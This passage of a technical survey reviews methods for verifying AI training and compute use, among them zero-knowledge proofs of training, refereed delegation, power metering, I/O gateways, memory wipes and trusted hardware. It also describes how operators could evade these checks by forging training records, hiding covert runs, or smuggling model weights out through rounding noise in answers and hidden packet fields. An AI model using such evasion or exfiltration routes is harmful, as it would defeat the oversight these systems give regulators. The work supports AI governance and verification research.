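*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that recursively combines proofs of individual training steps. The researchers tested it on VGG-11, an image recognition network with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per step. The final proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to check, however long the run was. But proving each step took 22 minutes (later papers cite about 15). At the 22-minute rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take 153 days to prove.

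zkDL is much faster. On a GPU, it proves a step in less than a second for an eight-layer network of about the same size, with 64 images per step. Once the prover has committed to a and s for every ReLU, the equations for different layers and steps no longer depend on one another, so it can prove them together in any order. It stacks the matrices from many steps into one larger table, and sum-check reduces the claims about all of them to a claim about a single matrix product.

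The prover must keep the intermediate values of all the steps in a stack until it has proved those steps. For a long run, it would probably have to divide the steps into several stacks and prove each one separately. Kaizen adds one step at a time, and the developer doesn't need to decide the number of steps in advance.

Both systems produce proofs for integer versions of small networks that have no softmax or attention. Since they appeared, most progress on language models has been in fine-tuning.

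### Proofs of fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. For each large matrix it adapts, it trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. With a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the thin matrices contain 65,536 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the original. Because the original weights don't change, the prover can commit to them once and reuse that commitment at every step.

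*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a proof system for LoRA fine-tuning, later renamed VeriLoRA. On one A100 GPU, proving a training step with a single example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Most fine-tuning uses several examples per step. Creating the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, although the part for the original weights doesn't have to be repeated. Verification took less than 4 seconds.

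The usual estimate is that VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as the plain training step. But for a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues measured an overhead of 5,000 times with 64 tokens and 11,100 times with 2,048. The prover also needs a lot of memory. For 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens, a step was too large for a 40-gigabyte GPU but ran in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one.

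VeriLoRA produces a separate set of proofs for each training step instead of one certificate for the whole run, and its proofs don't cover how the training examples are chosen. A developer could therefore skip data it had promised to use, and every step would still pass verification.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) address both problems in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. The developer commits to a manifest listing each data source, its licence and a quota for its use. The proof covers the selection of each batch, which the developer can keep private, and the updates by AdamW, a version of Adam. The system combines step proofs into a certificate for each epoch (one pass through the data), and the epoch certificates into one for the run. The run's certificate is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than 200 milliseconds to check.

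Proving a step with 2,048 tokens took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, so proving 10,000 steps would take two to four days at that rate. This is hard to compare with VeriLoRA because the paper doesn't report the size of the base model, and Xia and colleagues list it as using two to four GPUs. The system also replaces some operations with approximations that are easier to prove, which raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2% to 3%.

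Neither system shows how the developer made the original model. If the developer had trained that model on prohibited data, a proof of the fine-tuning would still be valid.

### Certifying the result instead of the path

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the developer prove the finished model's test score rather than any training steps. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as average prediction error, and the developer commits to the model. The auditor then reveals the test questions, and the developer runs the model on them and proves the score without revealing the weights. Because the developer commits before seeing the questions, it can't adjust the model to suit them.

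The work of proving doesn't depend on how long training lasted. For one 512-token sequence, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the main transformer operations, which the researchers measured separately, so a complete proof would take longer. At 131 seconds each, proving 1,000 test sequences would take about 36 hours.

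The paper's method is useful for compliance claims about the finished model, such as a minimum score on a safety test or a limit on how much the model's performance differs between two groups of people. Although the title includes the words "proof of training", the method doesn't show that any particular training took place, because a stolen model would get the same score as one the developer had trained itself. It also can't establish how much computing power the developer used or which data the developer left out.

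*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the developer proves that the model is close to the best possible one for the committed data, instead of proving each iteration. This works for methods such as logistic regression, which have a single best answer. A neural network can have many sets of weights that fit the data about equally well, so the same test would not show which run produced them.

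According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a developer using ZkAudit first proves that training on committed data produced a committed model. Auditors can then ask the developer to prove the value of any function of the data and weights, such as the number of copyrighted images. These later proofs can be small, but the developer still has to prove the training.

### Proving a sample of the steps

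The developer could instead commit to every step and prove only those that the verifier picks afterwards. Suppose proving a step takes 1,000 times as much computation as running it. If the verifier picks each step with probability 0.1%, the proofs take about as much computation as the training run. A developer that altered k steps goes undetected with probability 0.999ᵏ.

The table shows the chance of catching the developer if the proofs are allowed to use as much computation as the run itself. The last column uses the highest overhead that Xia and colleagues measured for VeriLoRA.

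| Altered steps | Overhead of 1,000 times | Overhead of 11,100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.6% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 59% |

These chances don't depend on the length of the run, so altering 1,000 steps is as risky in a run of 10,000 steps as in a run of a million.

A developer can cheat by altering a single step. For example, it could start from the agreed random weights, replace them at step 2 with those of a model trained elsewhere, and do everything else honestly. Only the proof for step 2 would fail, and the verifier would ask for it one time in 1,000. The verifier could make this harder by limiting how far the weights may move in a step. Proving that a step stayed within the limit takes much less work than proving a forward and backward pass, and replacing the model would then require many false steps. But a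 developer could still use a small amount of prohibited data in a single step without moving the weights unusually far.

Sampling also requires a record that the developer can't change after learning what the verifier chose to check. Xia and colleagues call this approach "commit first, prove later". They cite a system that commits to values at the boundaries between a model's blocks during fine-tuning, then re-runs a sample of the blocks in trusted hardware. The system added 11% to 36% to the training time. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

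*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) extends this idea to the largest models. Before training, the developer commits to the data, starting weights and a private description of the procedure. The verifier then picks some training examples at random, and the developer proves one complete step on them. During the run, the developer publishes commitments to intermediate values, and independent devices record the traffic between machines. The verifier can later ask for a proof of any step.

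Each of those proofs also relies on sampling. For a large matrix product, the developer proves only 4,605 randomly chosen entries of the result. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 1 in 10²⁰. If only one entry in a million is wrong, the chance of finding an error is about 0.5%. The system would prove the floating-point arithmetic that the GPU performed, including its rounding, by splitting each number into a sign, an exponent and a fraction.

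Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the commitments and reproducible arithmetic would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. The developer would also store the weights from the last 100 steps, which would take 81 terabytes. Keeping the weights from a million steps would take 810 petabytes. To let the verifier sample from the whole run, the developer would therefore probably have to save occasional checkpoints and recreate the steps between them.

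The proof of each step could also update a running count of operations, which would let a regulator enforce a compute threshold. But the count would be only as reliable as the sampling. Nobody has built the system yet, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working version to take about three years. They list 13 open problems, and their design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres.

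One open problem is a zero-knowledge proof of a backward pass for a network with at least a million parameters. The paper says this has never been demonstrated, but it overlooks Kaizen and zkDL, which both did it for networks with 10 million parameters. Those two systems used integers, though, and this design needs floating-point numbers.

### Refereed delegation

In refereed delegation, the client gives the same job to two or more servers. If they return different results, a referee works out which one is wrong by re-running a small part of the job. The client can be the referee. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts an earlier method by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum to machine learning.

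Suppose two servers train a model for eight steps and disagree about the final weights. In the original method, each server commits to its state after every step by publishing a hash. The referee compares the hashes from step 4, which match, then those from step 6, which differ, and finally those from step 5, which match. Both servers therefore started step 6 from the same state but ended it in different ones, so at least one of them made an error in that step. This binary search needs three comparisons for eight steps and 20 for a million.

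Hashing the state of a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 15 seconds, so doing it after every step would add a lot of work. In Verde, the servers first save only, say, 100 checkpoints. The referee finds the interval where the servers' hashes first differ, and the servers re-run only that interval with more frequent checkpoints. Three rounds are enough for a million steps. The servers repeat about 1% of the run, but storing the checkpoints takes a few terabytes.

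The referee then looks for the first disagreement within the step. Each server lists the operations in order, with hashes of their inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first entry that differs. There are three possibilities:

- The servers list different operations. The referee checks which one the client's program requires.
- They list different inputs. The referee traces the input back to an earlier value on which both servers agreed.
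- They agree on the inputs but not on the output. The referee re-runs the operation.

Re-running one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model, so a client with an ordinary computer can be the referee.

The method guarantees the right result if at least one server is honest. If all the servers report the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. The servers should therefore have different owners and preferably use different data centres.

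Two honest servers can also disagree because their GPUs round differently, and the referee would then blame one of them. Verde's RepOps library prevents this by performing floating-point operations in the same order on every device. Training a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters took 67% longer with RepOps on an A100 and 374% longer on the older T4. At 67% overhead, two servers together do about 3.3 times the original computation, compared with 1,000 times or more for a cryptographic proof.

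RepOps works only with 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU per server, while large training runs use lower precision and thousands of GPUs. Arun and colleagues also discuss a method that calculates at higher precision and records how it rounded the results. This method adds only 20% to 40% to the training time, but it produces 18 megabytes of records per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Refereed delegation also requires the developer to share its model and training data with the other servers and the referee. A company that rents machines to train its own model may accept this, but two competing developers would not.

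### Checkpoints and training transcripts

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, needs only one trainer. The developer saves checkpoints during training, along with the data and settings used between them. The verifier re-runs some of the intervals between checkpoints, usually those where the weights changed most. It accepts the record as genuine if its results match the developer's checkpoints within a tolerance, which is needed because the verifier's hardware may round differently from the developer's.

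A forger can use this tolerance to invent a training history for a stolen model. Suppose the stolen weight is 1, the declared starting weight is 0, and the verifier accepts differences of up to 0.01. The forger lists 100 intervals that each raise the weight by 0.01, and declares a learning rate so low that real training would hardly change the weight. When the verifier re-runs an interval, the weight stays almost where it was, which is close enough to the next checkpoint for the record to pass even though the forger has done no training.

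If the verifier checks only the intervals with the largest weight changes, a forger can train honestly for a few intervals with large changes and invent the rest. A forger who can choose the data after inventing the checkpoints can also design training examples that move the weights from one false checkpoint to the next. Arun and colleagues conclude that these methods lack rigorous guarantees and may suit only low-value tasks.

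A verifier can block many of these attacks. It can pick intervals at random after the developer has committed to the checkpoints. It can require a commitment to the data before training starts, and reject learning rates that are too low to be useful. If both sides use the same hardware and reproducible software, it can also demand an exact match, which leaves a forger no tolerance to exploit. Sampling will still probably miss a single false interval among many.

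Another method tests whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the data that the developer says it has just used. This gives the verifier some evidence without re-running anything. But Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that such tests can't reliably establish whether a model learned from a particular record, so they favour commitments made in advance.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed using records of this kind to enforce rules on large training runs. The developer would keep a transcript of how it trained the model, and the firmware on its AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. An inspector could later collect a snapshot, ask for the transcript of the run that produced it, and check that transcript, for example by re-running parts of the training. A snapshot that didn't match any transcript would be a sign of undeclared training.

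This connects the record to real chips, which the other methods in this section mostly don't. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Shavit considered cryptographic proofs too inefficient for long runs with billions of parameters. Re-running avoids that overhead, but the inspector needs access to the model and data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests re-running random samples in computing facilities with no outside connection, and switching to zero-knowledge proofs if they become a better option.

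### A frontier-scale run

If the developer's 90-day run on 30,000 chips has a million steps, proving all of them at an overhead of 1,000 times would take 30 million chips 90 days. The overhead for a frontier run could be far higher. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues of about 500,000 times, which would require 15 billion chips for the same 90 days.

If the developer spent 5% of the run's computation on proofs at an overhead of 1,000 times, it could prove about 50 steps. The verifier would then have a 95% chance of catching a developer that altered about 60,000 steps, or 6% of the run. With the same budget, an inspector who re-ran steps instead could check 50,000 of them and would have a 95% chance of catching a developer that altered only about 60 steps.

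Re-running is therefore the most practical way to check the correctness of a frontier run today, provided both sides trust the facility and can reproduce the arithmetic. Reproducing the arithmetic is difficult at this scale. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that deterministic software slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests on eight GPUs. But some ways of splitting a large model between chips need communication that loses 64% to 89% of its bandwidth when it has to be deterministic.

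A certified test score may be easier to obtain, because it needs only proofs of inference and a proof that the developer calculated the score correctly. Attestable reports a rate of 53 tokens a second on one GPU for its proofs of a 31-billion-parameter model, according to Xia and colleagues. At that rate, proving inference on 1,000 prompts of 1,024 tokens each would take about five and a half hours.

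| Method | Largest published test | Claims it could support for a frontier run today |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of every training step | 10 million parameters | None |
| Proof of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters | None for the original training; correctness of a short fine-tuning run on a much smaller model |
| Certified test score | 13 billion parameters, main operations only | None yet; compliance with a required score once a complete proof works at this scale, but nothing about how the developer trained the model |
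| Refereed delegation | About 1 billion parameters for training, 8 billion for fine-tuning, on one GPU | None until the arithmetic is reproducible across thousands of chips |
| Re-running parts of a committed record | No public test on a frontier run | Partial evidence of correctness, and of compliance with limits on data or compute, if a trusted facility can see the model and data |

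## What a correct proof leaves out about compute use

Suppose the developer with 30,000 chips declares every job it runs on 27,000 of them and proves each one correctly, but secretly trains a different model on the other 3,000 for the same 90 days. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, the hidden run could reach 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Every proof would still be valid, because the proofs don't cover which chips did the work or what the other chips were doing.

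A provider can even use proving to hide other work. A provider that serves customers with 10,000 GPUs and uses FlashProve to prove 1% of its answers needs another 7,000 to 9,500 GPUs for proving, which it also has to declare. A verifier can't tell from a finished proof how long it took to make. If the provider reported a 95-fold overhead but had a faster prover with only a 70-fold overhead, it would have 2,500 GPUs free for something else.

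Baker and colleagues describe three ways operators can also exaggerate how much compute other jobs use. The operator can claim to have run a job more times than it did, submit code with useless calculations and then skip them, or declare a model whose answers take much less computation to predict than to produce honestly, as in the Hollow-LLM attack. They consider the skipped calculations the hardest to deal with, because the result is the same without them and the operator can still do them later for any job the verifier checks.

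### Counting chip-hours

Compute accounting compares the declared work with what the chips could have done. In 90 days, 30,000 chips provide 64.8 million chip-hours, and the honestly declared jobs account for 58.3 million of them. The developer could say that the other chips were idle, or that the declared jobs ran on all 30,000 chips a little more slowly. The second explanation is plausible because chips rarely work at full speed, so the verifier needs its own measurement of how much work the chips did.

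A power meter on the supply cable is an obvious way to check for hidden work, because every operation uses energy and the meter doesn't depend on the operator's chips or software. But even a perfect meter could miss some hidden work, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much it could miss in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. On an NVIDIA A100, 32-bit operations took up to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, and 8-bit operations on zeros took 0.79. For 16-bit operations alone, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because some values switch more transistors than others.

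Suppose a chip's declared work is 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which could take anywhere from 110 to 219 watts. If the operator does this work with 110 watts, it can use the other 109 watts for hidden 8-bit operations, which add as little as 0.51 picojoules each. That is enough for about 214 trillion hidden operations a second, more than twice the declared number, and the total power would still be within the range for the declared work alone.

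Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Let h be the fraction of the chip's 16-bit capacity that the declared work uses. As a fraction of the same capacity, the hidden work can't exceed either of these limits:

- Energy: 2.14h + 0.26, where 0.26 reflects uncertainty about the chip's idle power
- Time: 2(1 − h), where the 2 reflects the higher speed of 8-bit operations

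At h = 0.42, both limits are about 1.16, so in the worst case the meter can't rule out hidden work exceeding the chip's 16-bit capacity.

Real schedules may not be able to reach this bound. In their test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of a chip's capacity by running the declared job on values that take little energy and filling the gap with 8-bit operations. The total energy stayed within the normal variation of an honest run. The table shows how the bound falls as the verifier knows more, with each row adding to the ones above it.

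| What the verifier knows | Most hidden work, as a fraction of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work takes, from rerunning it | 0.34 |
| That hidden work takes at least as much energy per operation as two transformer blocks they measured | 0.071 |
| That the chip was in use throughout, which narrows its idle power | 0.059 |

Rerunning lowers the bound this much only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, and nobody yet has a deployable way to measure it. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1. The figures also come from single A100s, and there is no formula yet for a whole data centre. Even if 0.059 applied to all of the developer's chips, the developer could still hide up to 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

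### Recording what leaves the data centre

A secretly trained model is of limited use if it can't leave the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that taps every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The gateway hashes all the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility and show that its declared jobs explain that data. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of the total amount of traffic.

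The gateway also has to stop an operator from hiding messages in unused packet header fields or in the timing of packets. It overwrites the unused fields with random numbers that both sides generate together, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule.

Hidden messages are harder to remove from the model's answers. Rounding differences force the verifier to tolerate small deviations when it reruns a job, and the operator can use these deviations to send a message. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how to detect an attacker who smuggles out a model's weights this way. From its results, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still get through. With 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three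 days. The developer's 30,000 chips would need about 15 days.

This estimate assumes that the chips serve customers at full capacity and that the operator controls every answer. The leak would shrink towards zero if the verifier could reproduce each answer exactly, which would require the operator to record details such as the software version and the number of requests it processed together. An operator could leak only about one kilobit a day from the same 200,000 GPUs by faking hardware failures as signals.

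Nobody has yet built the gateway. It would work only if information had no other way out, so the verifier would have to guard against radio signals, messages sent through power lines and people carrying out disks. The design doesn't limit hidden information coming in.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes to measure the leak directly. The verifier records commitments to the traffic, then picks an output and tests how well a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it. If the permitted computation gives a token probability p, the token carries −log₂ p bits that the computation doesn't explain. A token with probability 50% carries one unexplained bit, one with probability 93% carries about 0.1, and one with probability 100% carries none. The total number of unexplained bits limits how much of a hidden job's results could have left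 in the answers, and the verifier can calculate it without knowing what the hidden job was.

The proposal includes three ways to recompute the work without exposing the operator's secrets. The operator can recompute it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can recompute it inside one that the operator controls, or the operator can supply a zero-knowledge proof. The system is still a design, with a prototype planned.

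### Limiting traffic between groups of chips

Taps at the edge of a data centre don't stop a hidden training run inside it. Scher and Thiergart explored also using network equipment to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips, so that the groups can serve a model but can't easily train a large one together.

Suppose each group has 256 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. With about 200 bytes of packaging around each token, the group sends out roughly 0.8 gigabits a second, so a one-gigabit link is enough. To train a 100-billion-parameter model across several groups in the usual way, each group would have to send about 200 gigabytes of gradients at every step. Over the same link, this would take nearly half an hour per step, or five years for 100,000 steps.

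A single group could still perform up to 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days without using the link. An operator could also compress the gradients or exchange them less often. The limit would block legitimate training too, so it suits only clusters that the operator has declared for inference.

### Filling the memory

A training run can't continue without its current weights. If the developer had to erase all its memory every week, the hidden run on 3,000 chips would have to start over each time, and could reach at most 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 2.3 × 10²⁵.

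The operator proves that it has erased everything by filling the memory with random-looking data that the verifier can also calculate. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations. If the operator has kept 1% of the memory, each question has a 1% chance of exposing it, so 300 questions would expose it about 95% of the time. The deadline for each answer is too short for the operator to recalculate missing data or fetch it from another machine.

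samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, reports experiments with this method on NVIDIA H200 GPUs and their host computer. With a deadline of one millisecond, the host's processor had time to compute about 40,900 hashes. The experimenters therefore constructed the data so that recalculating a missing entry would take at least 65,536.

Based on these tests, erasing the working memory of one tray of GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes. Erasing the disks as well would take more than a day, because the test drive slowed sharply after the first few gigabytes. A smaller demonstration on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, erased an attached disk and more than 1,900 megabytes of the computer's 2 gigabytes of memory. In a data centre, the operator would have to fill all connected devices at the same time, because otherwise it could move hidden data from one to another.

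Erasing the memory also achieves little if the developer can keep a copy of the weights elsewhere. At 0.1 bits per token, the developer's 30,000 chips could send out about 450 gigabytes a week. After the erasure, the developer could bring the weights back disguised as a customer's files.

Some researchers have tried to design a software-only version that keeps the memory full while the chip does approved work, leaving no room for anything else. The general version depends on program obfuscation, which scrambles code so that the operator can run it but not understand it. This would add an enormous amount of computation. At least one designer of such a protocol doubts that there is a good reason to solve the problem. If two governments only want some chips to run an approved model, they could put the chips in a neutral country and have a technician from each side set up every server together.

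### Timing the chips

The verifier can also send the chips timed tasks, without erasing anything. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, developed four kinds:

- a search puzzle that occupies many parts of the chip at once
- a chain of calculations that the chip must do in order
- a large matrix product
- a test of whether data are in the GPU's own memory

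A verifier can send a chip matrix multiplication tasks and time the responses, since a chip that is busy with other work should respond late. The verifier can check each product with a method like Freivalds' check. This approach doesn't require trusted hardware, but Monfared and colleagues describe the response times as heuristic indicators, not proofs. An operator might pause a hidden job whenever a task arrives. More frequent tasks would make this harder, but would also take time and power away from legitimate work.

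### Chips that sign a record of their software

Trusted hardware relies instead on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip uses this key to sign a hash of the software loaded at start-up. An auditor can check this signed report, called an attestation, against the manufacturer's certificate. The chip runs the software normally, without the overhead of a cryptographic proof.

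Gloria Z (2026) argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that this method also has a commercial advantage. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use trusted hardware to convince customers that nobody can read their data. A regulator could ask for the same reports, so companies would have less new infrastructure to build.

But anyone with access to the manufacturer's keys could sign a report for software that never ran, even without a chip. Physical attacks, which NVIDIA's guarantee excludes, are also a threat, since Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who broke NVIDIA's protection at low cost. The signed hash also has to cover every setting that affects the software. The security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system and emphasised settings outside the hash as a source of vulnerabilities.

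Even an accurate attestation wouldn't rule out a hidden training run, because it typically covers only one virtual machine, a software-defined computer that may use only part of the hardware. The operator can start a second virtual machine without telling the auditor. Gloria Z estimates that 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. That number of operations is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI.

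### Do rivals need a chip that both can trust?

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, argues that rival countries should not try to develop such a chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding components, by changing how it treats the silicon, and that the change is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with very simple circuits.

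The paper's alternative is for each side to bring a computer it trusts and for another party to supply a third. All three receive the same data, and no result leaves the room unless they agree. An attacker would have to compromise all three in the same way to get a false result through. Both sides then need to inspect only simple parts, such as the glass splitters that copy light from one fibre into several. The fast chips that rerun AI jobs can remain untrusted, because the trusted computers don't send them the operator's claimed answer.

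Gloria Z is more hopeful about shared hardware, although she thinks the biggest problem is that it is hard to audit. Some commercial products already contain security chips with open designs, and demand for private AI gives companies a reason to make more of the process public. But manufacturing is still opaque, and people have to trust whoever creates the keys unless each chip can derive its identity from its own physical irregularities.

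For an agreement in the next few years, the case for separate computers is stronger, because inspectors can't make existing chips transparent. But comparing results works only at sites the verifier knows about, and Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared data centres from the scope of their design. Finding those sites requires reliable records of where chips go after they leave the factory. If the records depend on a tracking device in each chip, both sides have to trust that device.

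### Proving or rerunning a sample of jobs

Hashes of network traffic show only that the operator hasn't changed its records. The verifier still has to confirm that a declared job produces the recorded output, and verifiable delegation is one way to do this. Compute accounting needs the same check, since Kimpson and colleagues assume in all their bounds that the declared work ran.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* calculates what a daily sample of zero-knowledge proofs could establish. At zkLLM's speed for a 13-billion-parameter model, one GPU can prove about 108 requests a day. Setting aside 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 would allow about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the recorded requests were non-compliant.

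By the paper's estimate, each proof would take 10 times as long for a model 100 times larger, so the same assurance would require 1,000 GPUs. The estimate extrapolates a trend from much smaller models. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, the operator would need 10,000 GPUs, or 5% of the fleet.

Rerunning a job takes far less computation than proving it. One pass of the 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens needs about 5 × 10¹³ operations, which take an A100 half a second at a third of its top speed. One GPU could therefore rerun about 170,000 requests a day, while proving that many would take about 1,500 GPUs. The advantage shrinks if the verifier has to imitate another chip's rounding in software.

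A rerun can also reproduce the floating-point arithmetic that the operator used, whereas most proofs cover a quantised version of the model. And it lets the verifier measure the time and energy that the job takes. Compute accounting requires these measurements, and a proof doesn't provide them.

Rerunning exposes the operator's weights and customer data to the verifier's computers. The working paper proposes putting those computers in an isolated, guarded room inside each data centre, possibly as small as three server racks. It warns that leaking even a few bits to the verifier could matter. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require the two sides to agree on such a room, so a small daily sample of proofs may be worth the extra computation for the most sensitive jobs.

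Neither method can find the hidden training run by itself, because a sample of declared jobs doesn't include it. But if the verifier can establish that all 30,000 chips were busy, the developer has to invent jobs to account for the 3,000 chips used in the hidden run. If the invented jobs made up a tenth of the declared jobs, 50 random checks would have a 99.5% chance of picking at least one of them.
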